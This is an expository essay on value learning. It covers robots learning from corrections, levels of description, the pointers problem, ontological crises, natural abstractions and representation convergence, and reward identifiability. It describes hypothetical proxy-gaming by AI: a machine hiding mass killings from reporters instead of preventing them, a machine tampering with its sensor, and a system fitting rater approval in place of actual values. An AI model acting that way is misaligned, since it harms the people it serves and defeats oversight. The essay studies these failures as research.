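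Their robot uses that clue. It calculates the gentlest push, u*, that would have produced the same change in the features it knows about, and compares this with the actual push, u:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and β̂ estimates the β of the Boltzmann model. With k = 7, if the actual push has a squared size of 10 and the gentlest push with the same effect has 9, β̂ is 3.5. If the gentlest push has only 1, β̂ is 0.39, and the actual push was a very inefficient way to get that change. The robot uses examples for which the researchers knew the answer to turn β̂ into a probability that the person was correcting something the robot knows about. The lower the probability, the less the robot learns from the push.

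Twelve people tested this cautious robot against one that took every push at face value. When people corrected a feature that the robots lacked, the cautious robot's movements were significantly closer to the ones they wanted. When the robots had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning by the cautious robot.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to full demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint belief about the person's feature weights and β. If β is low whatever the weights are, the robot infers that none of its hypotheses explains what the person is doing.

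Bobu and colleagues acknowledge an important weakness in the method. If the person wants something outside the model space but the robot can still explain their input fairly well, the robot treats the mismatch as slight noise. A richer model space makes this more likely because it offers more ways to explain each input. The robot then needs much more input, enough that no single hypothesis can explain all of it. The method would miss the misreading of the egg buyer, since price explains the buyer's choices as well as anything could. To catch the mistake, the learner would need to see the buyer refuse something that a lover of high prices would take, such as an even more expensive box from caged hens.

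Detecting that something is missing also doesn't reveal what it is. The 2018 robot responded by learning less, while more recent robots ask for help. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that people are consistent about the things they attend to. Suppose that in ten demonstrations someone always keeps a coffee cup upright but passes a laptop at very different distances. They may not mind about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, so it tells the person that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind.

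In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations that followed such an explanation improved the learned reward function by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst movements available. Demonstrations without any guidance made it worse by 0.018. These effects are small, and the explanation accounts for only part of the improvement. The learning algorithm also gave the new demonstrations extra weight on the feature the robot had named. Without that weighting, demonstrations that followed an explanation made the reward function worse by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. They also ensured that the explanation always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether the robot could find it.

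The follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with questions in which people choose between two movements. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person demonstrated well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and looks for pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features. In simulation, this method did up to 30.8% better than the standard one when the robot could ask only a few questions.

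Both methods assume that someone has already supplied a list of candidate features. They would help a learner that has a variable for humane treatment with an uncertain weight, but not one that records only the price. Language models could supply longer lists, and Merker and colleagues already use one to screen out features that don't matter to the task. Any current language model would very likely mention the hens' treatment if asked what egg buyers care about. Asking a language model is probably the most practical protection against leaving out a familiar concern, though it will do less for a concern that few people have put into words.

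### Why not describe everything?

We could avoid the risk of leaving out variables by including all of them. A description that records every molecule never merges two different states, so it meets both conditions.

One problem with a finer description is that the learner needs far more data. Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, so 20 of them give about a million states. If the learner gives every state its own reward, it has to see people choose in all of them, and at the level of molecules no situation occurs twice.

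Too much detail also makes it too easy to explain what people do. Someone who goes to work every morning and home every evening looks inconsistent to a learner that ignores the time of day, because they seem to prefer each place to the other. Adding the time fixes this. But if the learner keeps adding detail, it can explain any action as what the person wanted at that moment. It could infer that Alice wanted to relax on each of eight particular dates, but then it couldn't predict what she would do on a ninth date.

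In *Alignment By Default*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a problem that unlimited data would not solve. A model that simulated every molecule in a group of people could predict everything they do, including whatever they do because of their values. It would contain their values in the same way the people themselves do. But the model would not specify which patterns among trillions of simulated molecules amount to a person getting what they want, and someone building a machine to pursue those values would need that specification. Wentworth calls it the embedding of values in the model, and argues that finding it is harder than building a model that contains them.

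Like φ, the embedding connects the detailed states to the coarser terms in which people have values. Using a molecule-level model therefore only postpones the choice of a level of description.

Wentworth points out that the same is true of trees. A molecule-level model of a forest contains every tree in it, but counting them requires a rule for which molecules belong to a tree. Neural networks trained to predict often develop something simple that responds to trees, sometimes a single neuron. Wentworth puts the chance of a similarly simple representation of human values at about 70%, reasoning that values, like trees, are probably a natural abstraction. A natural abstraction is a concept that many different learners are expected to form because it summarises what matters for prediction at a distance.

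### A narrow zone

Charlie Steiner, who also writes about AI alignment, is less optimistic. In *The AI is the model*, Steiner argues that people have desires only when described at a suitable level of abstraction, and that no single level is the true one. Steiner thinks the suitable levels form a narrow zone, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. Hormone levels are below this zone and the proportion of households that buy free-range eggs is above it, so neither describes somebody wanting something.

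Steiner argues that scoring a learner by its predictions pushes it below the zone. The coarse description is a function of the detailed one, so the detailed one contains all the information the coarse one has about a person's next action. With unlimited data and computing power, predictions from the detailed description are never worse and usually better.

The main example in Steiner's *Humans aren't agents* is a thermostat that turns on the furnace whenever its sensor reads below a set temperature. In an ordinary house, it is natural to say that the thermostat wants the house to be at that temperature. If somebody blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat does nothing about it, and now seems to want only the downstairs to be warm. An observer can keep revising the description to cover more situations, but each revision is more mechanical than the last. Eventually the thermostat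 "wants" to raise its output when one voltage is lower than another, and the word "wants" adds nothing to the description.

Steiner thinks that different descriptions of what people want are useful in different environments. In the environment of their distant ancestors, people behave as if they want fresh fruit and vegetables. If crisps are available, they eat those, and an observer has to say that they want things that taste good. Someone injected with heroin behaves as if they want more heroin, which an observer can predict only by turning to anatomy and chemistry. Steiner denies that any of these descriptions gives the person's true values. A machine that learns human values therefore cannot simply assume that people are agents and infer what they want from their behaviour. It may have to learn from people how they model one another, and use that kind of model in its plans.

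Several commenters disagreed. One saw no reason for values to exclude biology or population statistics, since they wanted their own body to stay healthy and a large population to live happily. They added that if the machine understood the level below their values, it could express their values in those terms, which sounded like good news. Steiner replied that the zone concerns the language in which people have a preference, not its subject. Someone who wants to be healthy doesn't specify what each cell should do. At present, a learner that recorded the wish as "healthy" would recommend much the same things as one that recorded it as a list of working organs. But if artificial organs became better than natural ones, the person might happily accept them, while a machine trying to preserve the listed organs would refuse.

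The same commenter argued that Steiner's reasoning proves too much, because different brains encode concepts differently and yet a visitor to a foreign country who makes an honest effort can learn what people there value. Steiner accepted that this works for everyday life, but thought that people who agree about everyday cases can still disagree widely about trolley problems or visions of utopia. A successful visitor probably learns the local concepts, mostly through conversation. A visitor who saw only snippets of behaviour and couldn't talk to anyone would do much worse, and Steiner thinks many value learning schemes put the machine in that position.

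The commenter also suggested that this is ordinary generalisation, which machine learning has to improve anyway. The system could find every reasonable way of extending what it has learned, construct cases where these extensions give different results, and ask people about those cases. The egg learner should do this, and it is a good approach whenever people can answer the question. Steiner worried that the data alone cannot determine how to go beyond the data, so the extra information has to come from the design of the learner. Steiner also worried that people may give hasty or contradictory answers about the cases that matter most.

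One commenter objected to the thermostat comparison because nobody who modelled a person as a complicated thermostat would predict that the person would write an essay about people being thermostats. Knowing what someone wants also makes prediction much simpler. Anyone can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat a random chess player, without being able to predict any of his moves, because they know that he wants to win and is good at chess. Steiner replied that a model might divide the function of "wanting" among several psychological parts, and reproduce everything people say about their wants without any part that represents them. Someone else said that people, unlike thermostats, can introspect on their desires. Steiner mostly agreed, but noted that introspection is better at producing talk than at ranking states of the world.

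The Kasparov example is the strongest of these objections because it shows when a learner would stay inside the zone. A learner with limited computing power cannot track individual molecules, so it has to use concepts that predict well with little computation, which for people include beliefs and desires. Wentworth relies on the same point, and no real system is close to simulating a person molecule by molecule. A milder version of Steiner's worry still applies to ordinary systems. For a program that predicts which links people click, the position of each link on the screen may be more useful than what the reader hopes to find out.

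### Ninety-nine dull days

Limited learners can also settle on a description that is too coarse. Simple arithmetic shows how easily this happens in Steinhardt and Evans's example of a person who spends 99 days on a dull task to reach a goal on day 100.

A common way to score predictions is to add up −ln p over all the observations, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. The unit is the nat, and lower totals are better. Suppose one model describes a person as enjoying dull tasks and gives a 99% probability that they will do one on any given day. If the person does one on each of the first 99 days but not on the 100th, the model scores −ln 0.99 = 0.010 on each of the first 99 days and −ln 0.01 = 4.6 on the last, a total of 5.6 nats.

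The other model is of the right kind because it includes the goal, but it is slightly wrong about how the person pursues it. Perhaps it predicts more days off than they take. If it gives a probability of 94% to what they do each day, including day 100, it loses 100 × 0.062 = 6.2 nats. The theory that the person enjoys dull tasks therefore scores better, by odds of about 1.8 to 1. After ten such projects with the same result, the odds are about 356 to 1. The model that includes the goal would need to average nearly 95% a day to match that theory's score.

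Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions that matter most. If day 100 counted ten times, the totals would be 47 nats for the wrong theory and 6.7 for the right one. But choosing these weights would require knowing that day 100 was special, which is most of what the learner was supposed to find out.

A more promising reply is that the comparison is too crude, because it scores only whether the person did the dull task. Somebody who is studying for an exam skips the chapters that aren't on the syllabus and works through old papers. Somebody who just enjoys reading textbooks has no reason to do either. The model that includes the goal could predict these details. It is behind by 0.59 nats, so it would catch up over 99 days if it made each day's details just 0.6% more probable than the other model did.

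Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable, but answer it with a warning from the history of language modelling. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. Yet for decades, simpler models that treated language as a string, and guessed each word from the few before it, did better than models with such trees built in. The trees mattered mainly in uncommon sentences, where words far apart depend on each other, so modelling them correctly hardly improved predictions overall.

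Language modelling has changed enormously since they wrote this, but the models that now write fluent prose and most of the leading AI companies' code still have no parse trees built in, so in that respect the warning has held up. However, researchers who looked inside trained networks found that they represent a good deal of grammatical structure. With enough text and a flexible enough model, there were enough uncommon sentences to make learning the structure worthwhile for prediction alone.

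This makes the objection stronger than it was when Steinhardt and Evans answered it. A large learner with detailed records of many people's projects may well come to represent their goals, because goals help to predict many small things. But nobody labelled the grammar inside those networks. Researchers could find it because linguists had already worked out what a parse tree is and could check candidates against sentences they had analysed by hand. There is no agreed analysis of human values to check against.

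## When the person and the machine use different concepts

People have models of the world, as machines do, and their values are defined in terms of those models. The egg buyer cares how the hens feel but has never observed it. The buyer infers it from labels, photographs and general knowledge of animals, so the hens' welfare is a latent variable in the buyer's model. To act on the buyer's concern, the machine has to find what corresponds to that variable in its own model, but there may be no counterpart.

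John Wentworth described this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). A concept like "happiness" seems to the person to point at something in the world, and the problem is to say what that is in terms a machine could use.

### Ghosts and unreported killings

People care about things they will never observe, such as whether a stranger on another continent is happy. They also care about how these things actually are. Someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope that the friend has really had a good life, and not just hope to be told so.

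In Wentworth's formal version, the person is an ideal reasoner who chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[u(Λ) | a]

Λ stands for the latent variables in the person's model, u is their utility function, and the expectation E uses their own probabilities. Even this flawless person acts on an estimate of u(Λ), because they never learn Λ. A machine that watches them gets evidence about that estimate, but they want the machine to improve u(Λ) itself.

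Wentworth imagines a machine that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one of them, a mass killing is taking place in a remote country. Unless the machine already treats the killing as important, the pictures probably won't show it, so the person ranks this world as high as an otherwise identical one without the killing. For a few other worlds, the pictures show news reports about mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The rankings fit the hypothesis that the person wants no mass killings in the news. A machine that acted on this hypothesis could prevent killings, or it could prevent reporters from finding out about them, which may be easier.

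Wentworth agrees with the obvious remedy, which is to have the machine improve the real thing instead of the person's estimate of it, but points out that this makes sense only if the real thing exists. For example, somebody might want ghosts to be happy, and would not be satisfied if a machine merely convinced them that the ghosts were happy. If there are no ghosts, the machine can't do what this person wants, and their values don't determine what it should do instead.

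The person could rank the machine's possible actions instead of pictures of the results. This works only if they can predict the results of each action. People can't work out all the effects of a complicated plan, and some plans don't fit into their model. Someone who lived before modern biology could not have ranked a plan that relied on genetic engineering.

Steinhardt's warning about latent variables concerned the machine's model, such as the drinks model without temperature. Wentworth thinks the pointers problem is more severe, because the inputs to human values are variables in the human's model, which designers cannot choose. If a machine uses that model, it adopts the person's mistakes about the world, such as a belief in ghosts. The problem remains if the machine uses a better model, even a perfect one, because that model may have no variable for what the person cares about.

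Ghosts are an extreme case. Most of what people care about, such as their children's health, plainly exists, and Wentworth accepts that "tree" refers to a real pattern that even an alien could recognise. The harder cases are probably concepts that work well enough in everyday life but match several things, or nothing exactly, in a more accurate model. "Honour" and "natural death" may be examples.

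### Carrying a goal into a new model

A single machine can have the same problem when it replaces its model. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. Suppose programmers give a machine the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer refers to anything in its model.

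Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the programmers care about the room, and the reading is only a proxy for it. The machine might also tamper with the sensor.

De Blanc instead proposes translating the goal. The machine looks for a map φ from each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to a probability distribution over old states. If U is the utility function on the old states, a new state s gets the utility U(φ(s)), or the expected value of U under φ(s) if φ(s) is a distribution.

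To find φ, the machine also looks for a second map, from old states back to new ones. It translates a new state into the old model, uses that model to predict what an action would do, and translates the result back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction. The machine makes the same comparison in the other direction and checks that the two models predict similar observations. It then chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total disagreement, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

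De Blanc tried this on a machine whose world model is a corridor of four cells. The machine can move left or right, it can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the method matched the ends of the old corridor with the ends of the new one, and split the centre cell of the new corridor between the two middle cells of the old one. The last column below applies de Blanc's map to a different goal, standing in the second cell from the left.

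| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The method leaves De Blanc's goal unchanged. The other goal now gives the middle cell half credit, because that cell behaves partly like the old second cell. Whether this is right depends on why someone wanted the machine in the second cell. If it was because that cell has the only window, the middle cell should get no credit. The method can't take this into account, because it compares only the models' behaviour. It also matches every new state to some old counterpart, so it would return an answer even for a goal that never referred to anything real. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models,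 and offers it as a starting point.

### When the features of a goal come apart

The philosopher and AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happened to the second cell. A goal makes sense in one model, but in a more detailed model each old situation corresponds to several new ones, and features that used to occur together no longer do.

In *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong gives the example of someone who was a Croatian, a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. In the 1980s, one policy could satisfy all three loyalties. After Yugoslavia broke up in the early 1990s, this person had to choose between them, and nothing they had done before settled the choice. A simpler example is a factory robot that sorts blue, furry, egg-shaped objects containing vanadium from red, smooth cubes containing palladium. The robot can sort perfectly using any one of these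 features until it receives a red, furry egg containing vanadium, which matches the second group in colour and the first in everything else.

Splintering differs from the error made by the robot that threw papers in the bin. The robot could have learned what the owner of that office wanted by asking, because the owner had always preferred the filing cabinet. Asking the Yugoslav nationalist of 1985 to choose between nation and party might not have helped, because he may have had no preference between them.

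Armstrong therefore separates cases in which only the machine is confused from cases in which people are too. If a robot is supposed to put one toy brick on top of another and turns the brick upside down instead, anyone can see that this doesn't count, and human feedback will correct it. When people have not yet decided what their own concept covers, feedback alone isn't enough. People usually use rules of thumb to extend old principles to new cases. Armstrong would like machines to learn these rules, and to become cautious or ask for help whenever a concept starts to splinter.

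This avoids the need for a moral theory that is valid in every possible world, since the machine only has to handle the transitions it encounters, but it does have to detect them. In a discussion of the idea, an engineer pointed out that the many ways to measure a learner's uncertainty are useful but shouldn't be expected to catch every bad situation in advance. For example, a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs may label a white cat as a dog with high confidence.

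### The natural abstraction hypothesis

These problems would be much smaller if people and machines tended to form the same concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, they do for a large class of concepts, because those concepts depend mainly on the world.

Wentworth's argument for it is about which information remains useful at a distance. Most facts about a tree, such as the position of each cell, have no noticeable effect on anything far away, because random disturbances in between drown them out. A few facts do help to predict distant things. For example, knowing what one oak looks like helps to predict what other oaks look like. A system with limited memory that has to make such predictions, whether a brain or a neural network, should keep those few facts and discard the rest.

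In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth extends this to people, arguing that "human" is a natural abstraction just as "tree" is, and that humans have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. Wentworth's 70% estimate for a simple representation of human values rests on this comparison. Wentworth later clarified that the figure referred to the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, and raised it to at least 85%. Wentworth was less certain that the values themselves are a natural abstraction, because they differ so much between distant cultures.

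The clarification weakens the claim, but the pointers problem is about the inputs. If a machine has a concept that matches "other people's happiness", it can at least consider whether someone values it. It would still have to learn how much they value it and what they would give up for it.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth gives a 10–20% probability that the hypothesis basically fails, and thinks most plans for making advanced AI safe would then fail too. A machine that cannot represent what people mean by their words cannot reliably follow their instructions. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that human and machine concepts are likely to match well for things like electrons and less well for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. A machine that never experiences effort, for example, might have no concept of "easy to understand",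 or might have several that divide things up differently. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective.

Another participant in the discussion answered that anything that has to predict people will need to represent what they are pursuing, including what they find easy or appealing, even if it has no similar traits itself. This seems right for machines that often deal with people. A doctor can learn what causes a patient pain without feeling it, and so could a machine. It doesn't follow that the machine would share the values it represents, and the participant didn't think so either.

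### A theorem about shared concepts

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a more exact version of the idea in *Natural Latents*. They consider two reasoners, such as a person and a machine, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with quite different latent variables. The theorem gives conditions under which one reasoner can be sure that their own latent variable is a function of whatever the other uses, so that a translation exists.

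The variable has to meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once its value is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out its value.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is the standard example. A thermometer in either half of a container gives the same reading, and once the temperature is known, examining the molecules in one half gives no further information about the molecules in the other.

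Suppose the person's latent variable is natural. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the machine's variable also satisfies mediation, so it contains all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Either part alone reveals the value of the person's variable, so that value is part of the shared information. The machine's variable must therefore determine the person's variable.

The converse of the theorem also holds: translation is guaranteed only if the person's variable is a natural latent. The machine could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, since X₁ trivially satisfies mediation. A guaranteed translation therefore requires that X₁ alone determine the person's variable, and by the same argument X₂ alone must determine it too.

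In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this. Either batch nearly always reveals the majority in the other, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. Any latent variable that explains the connection between the batches must then determine the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

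The same calculation gives a weaker guarantee for happiness. Suppose someone is happy half the time, and their face and voice each show it correctly 90% of the time, independently of each other. Seeing only the face leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether they are happy, and so does hearing only the voice. The theorem guarantees only that the machine's variable leaves at most 0.94 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing. With five independent signs on each side instead of one, the limit falls to 0.09 bits, so the guarantee is strong for states that produce many independent signs.

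But if the person is pretending, their face and voice mislead in the same way. Both reliably reveal how happy the person seems, so that is the variable the machine is certain to have. Similarly, the killing that never reaches the news leaves plenty of traces in the world but none in the pictures.

The theorem's assumption that both reasoners make the same predictions is an important limit. They need to agree only about the two parts of the world in question, so the person does not have to be right about everything. But somebody who believes in ghosts will predict different noises from the attic than a machine that doesn't, and the theorem does not apply to those noises. It also does not cover the hardest cases of the pointers problem, where the person's model predicts worse than the machine's.

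The theorem also does not show that natural latents exist for most of the concepts people care about. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises the literature for having too few worked examples and for connecting the mathematics to them too loosely. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of only one to ten people working full-time. Wentworth's own 2025 update, *The Plan*, calls natural latents a major foothold but reports that the main focus of the work has shifted elsewhere.

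### Too many natural concepts

Even if natural abstractions are common, a machine may pick the wrong one. Robert Adragna observed that any collection of data contains a huge number of them. "Dog" is a natural latent for a set of dogs, but "dog with three legs and grey fur" is also a natural latent for the three-legged grey dogs in that set.

Steiner (2022), in *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, argues that people have several ways of talking about what somebody wants, each with its own concept that could be called "human values". A friend, a doctor and an economist might give different accounts of what the same patient wants, and each account would be useful for predicting something. Steiner thinks that if one of these concepts is natural, nearly all of them probably are, and there may even be a continuum of them. Most of what is needed to specify human values would then come from the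 structure of the world, but people would still have to choose their examples carefully to pick out the version they meant.

One reader replied to Steiner that some abstractions are more natural than others, and that a machine will tend to use the one that efficient learners find easiest, so the large number of alternatives may not matter much. But the same reader guessed that the easiest concept is something simpler than the values people would be happy to see a powerful machine pursue. Another reader objected that this is exactly the problem Steiner had described, and I see no good answer to that objection.

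### Different senses and different aims

A learner's concepts also depend on what it can observe. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that one could keep a system from forming any given abstraction by changing its sensors. For example, a system whose camera records only brightness will never form a concept of blue. Wentworth accepts that concepts depend on data. He says that people who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but would recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they were somewhere snowy. This answer works when the machine can get the missing observations.

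Differences in aims may be harder to remove. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that brains and networks represent what matters for their own way of life, which depends on their senses, goals, resources and possible actions. *Umwelt* is a biologist's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A network trained to recognise dog breeds picks up different features from one trained to find tumours, and neither has a better model of the world than the other. Bosch and colleagues doubt that a bee with a bigger brain and more data would see the world as people do.

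They accept that some concepts are shared. Sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, for example. But they expect concepts to match only where the demands on two systems overlap, and many human concepts depend on human uses. Chairs have little in common except that one person can sit on them, which would hardly matter to something that never sits. On this view, a machine that predicts or assists people should come to share more of their concepts than one that designs computer chips, because tracking what matters to people is more useful for its task.

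### Do trained networks form matching concepts?

Much of the recent evidence concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a single model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that concepts converge.

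The main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, the researchers found the ten pictures that an image network represented most similarly and the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly, then counted how many items were on both lists. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with far more pictures to choose from. The average overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 pictures, where chance would give about 1%, to 0.8% with 15 million. Agreement between two image networks, or between two language models, persisted as the collection grew.

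In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be any other car, so the image network and the language model agree. In a large one, the image network's nearest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Stronger language models and richer captions did not eliminate the difference.

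In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found a different flaw in the evidence. Some similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the pairs and measured how much similarity appeared by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still agreed on which items are close neighbours.

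*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reconciles the two results by ranking the tests by how much agreement they require. Full convergence requires the most. Overlap between neighbours is one of the weaker tests, so passing it is weak evidence of full convergence. The paper also attributes the fall that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to their use of a fixed number of neighbours, which makes the test stricter as the collection grows. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

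If machines share people's broad categories, that is encouraging for value learning, but it may not be enough. A machine that shares the buyer's category "box of eggs" may not distinguish the boxes by how the hens lived. It may also miss other details within a broad category, such as the difference between a real smile and a forced one, or between a sleeping patient and a sedated one.

These studies compare networks with one another, and networks resemble people less closely. Bosch and colleagues point out that many image networks rely on texture where people rely on shape, and that networks rarely match human brain data as well as people match each other. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) examined networks used to model human decisions. Networks trained on abstract symbols imitated human behaviour poorly, but retraining their input connections on natural inputs improved the imitation. The gap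 seemed to come more from how the networks represented their inputs than from how they processed them, which supports the argument about sensors.

Current language models are the most obvious reason to hope that machines will share human concepts. They discuss happiness, honour and consent fluently, and if asked, any of them would explain that an unreported mass killing is as bad as a reported one. They learned this from human text, so it doesn't show that an independent learner would arrive at the same concepts. That may not matter in practice, as long as machines keep learning from human text and later training doesn't change the concepts much.

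Finding a concept inside a network and using it as a target is harder than getting the network to talk about it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested methods that split a network's activity into separate features. Each feature typically responded to only one known concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Adjusting a single feature often changed several concepts at once, even under idealised conditions. This counts against the simplest version of Wentworth's hope, that a few neurons stand for what people value and engineers can connect a machine's goal to them.

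### Does a match help a machine learn values?

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this in a simulation. A program repeatedly chose among actions with moral scores from −3 to 3 and received a noisy reward based on the score. It also had a table of how similar the 50 actions were to one another, which let it guess the score of an action it had not tried. The researchers corrupted this table to different degrees in more than 2,300 runs. The closer the table was to the correct one, the faster the program learned and the fewer immoral actions it took while learning. For one type of program, the correlation between the table's accuracy and the number of immoral actions was −0.80. With a badly corrupted table, the programs did worse than a standard method that ignored similarity.

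The simulation makes the benefit look larger than it probably is, because the researchers calculated the similarities from the moral scores. Two actions with scores of 3 and 1 got a similarity of 4, while two with scores of 3 and −2 got 1. The correct table therefore already contained most of what the program was supposed to learn.

Their second experiment avoids this. They collected moral ratings and similarity judgements of 50 described actions from 220 people, and compared the similarity judgements with those of various language models. Models with more human-like similarity judgements again learned the moral ratings faster and chose fewer immoral actions. This is better evidence that shared concepts help, although more capable models may simply do better at both tasks.

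A machine can have the right concept of human values without using it. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth considers a system that first learns to predict the world and then trains on data about what people want, which is roughly how companies now build language models. The system could fit these data by using its concept of human values or by modelling the process that produced them, such as raters comparing answers. It will use the concept of values only if the data are good enough to point to it but too noisy to reveal how the raters go wrong. Wentworth was not sure that such data exist, and gave this path a 10–20% chance of success even if the system already had a simple representation of human values. With enough precise data, a model of what raters approve will predict their ratings better than a model of what they value, because it also predicts when they will approve of an outcome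 because they did not see the harm, such as mass graves.

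## What behaviour leaves undetermined

A machine might still fail to learn what a person wants even if it shares all our concepts and its model space contains the truth. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind the machine receives would single it out. Often several reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, so observing that behaviour never changes the odds the machine initially assigned between them.

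The harm from this depends mainly on whether the learner has an accurate model of how the person turns wants into actions. Much of the mathematics assumes that it has one.

### The man in the garden

Suppose a retired man is either in his house or in his garden, and each hour he chooses whether to stay or move. Going out takes effort, so it is worth −1 to him. Each hour he chooses to stay in the garden is worth 1, and everything else is worth 0. His discount factor γ is 0.9.

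Staying in the garden for good is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From the house, going out now is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and waiting an hour first is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so he prefers going out now by 0.8. From the garden, going in and coming straight back out is also worth 7.2, so he prefers staying out by 2.8.

Now choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and change the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′:

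R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is **potential shaping**. With a potential of 0 for the house and 20 for the garden, the rewards become:

| Move | Original reward R | Shaped reward R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the house | 0 | 0 |
| Go out | −1 | −1 + 18 = 17 |
| Stay in the garden | 1 | 1 + 18 − 20 = −1 |
| Go in | 0 | −20 |

Under R, he enjoys being in the garden and slightly minds the effort of getting there, whereas under R′ he loves arriving, dislikes every hour there, and stays only because leaving would be worse. Yet the differences in value between his options, which drive his choices, are the same. Under R′, staying in the garden for good is worth −10, so going out is worth 17 − 9 = 8 and putting it off is again worth 7.2. Staying out still beats going in by 2.8. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, either reward function has him going out 69% of the time when he is indoors and staying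 out 94% of the time when he is in the garden.

The potentials don't change which plan is best, because they cancel from one move to the next. Each move adds γΦ(s′), and the next move subtracts Φ(s′), which is discounted by one more step and so also equals γΦ(s′). Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every plan that begins there.

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), as a way to give a learning machine extra rewards without changing which policy is best. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the rewards is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless one knows more about the environment. This limits value learning, because observing the best policy cannot reveal a change that never affects it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, in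 the standard model with random choices, behaviour determines the rewards for actions only up to potential shaping, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions.

Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ = c/(γ − 1) in every state. It leaves the best policy unchanged as long as nobody can change the number of steps. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, but it changes the behaviour of a Boltzmann chooser, whose mistakes become rarer as the rewards are scaled up. The learner can infer the scale of the rewards from this behaviour only if β is already known, because doubling the rewards has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β.

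A person who makes mistakes therefore reveals more than one who chooses perfectly. A perfect chooser would always go out and never come in, so the learner could infer the order of his options but not the gaps of 0.8 and 2.8. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If the person follows the Boltzmann or the maximum causal entropy model, and the learner knows this, the reward function it learns ranks all policies in the right order for the environment where it observed the person. If the person chooses perfectly, the learner can recover the best policies but usually not the order of the rest.

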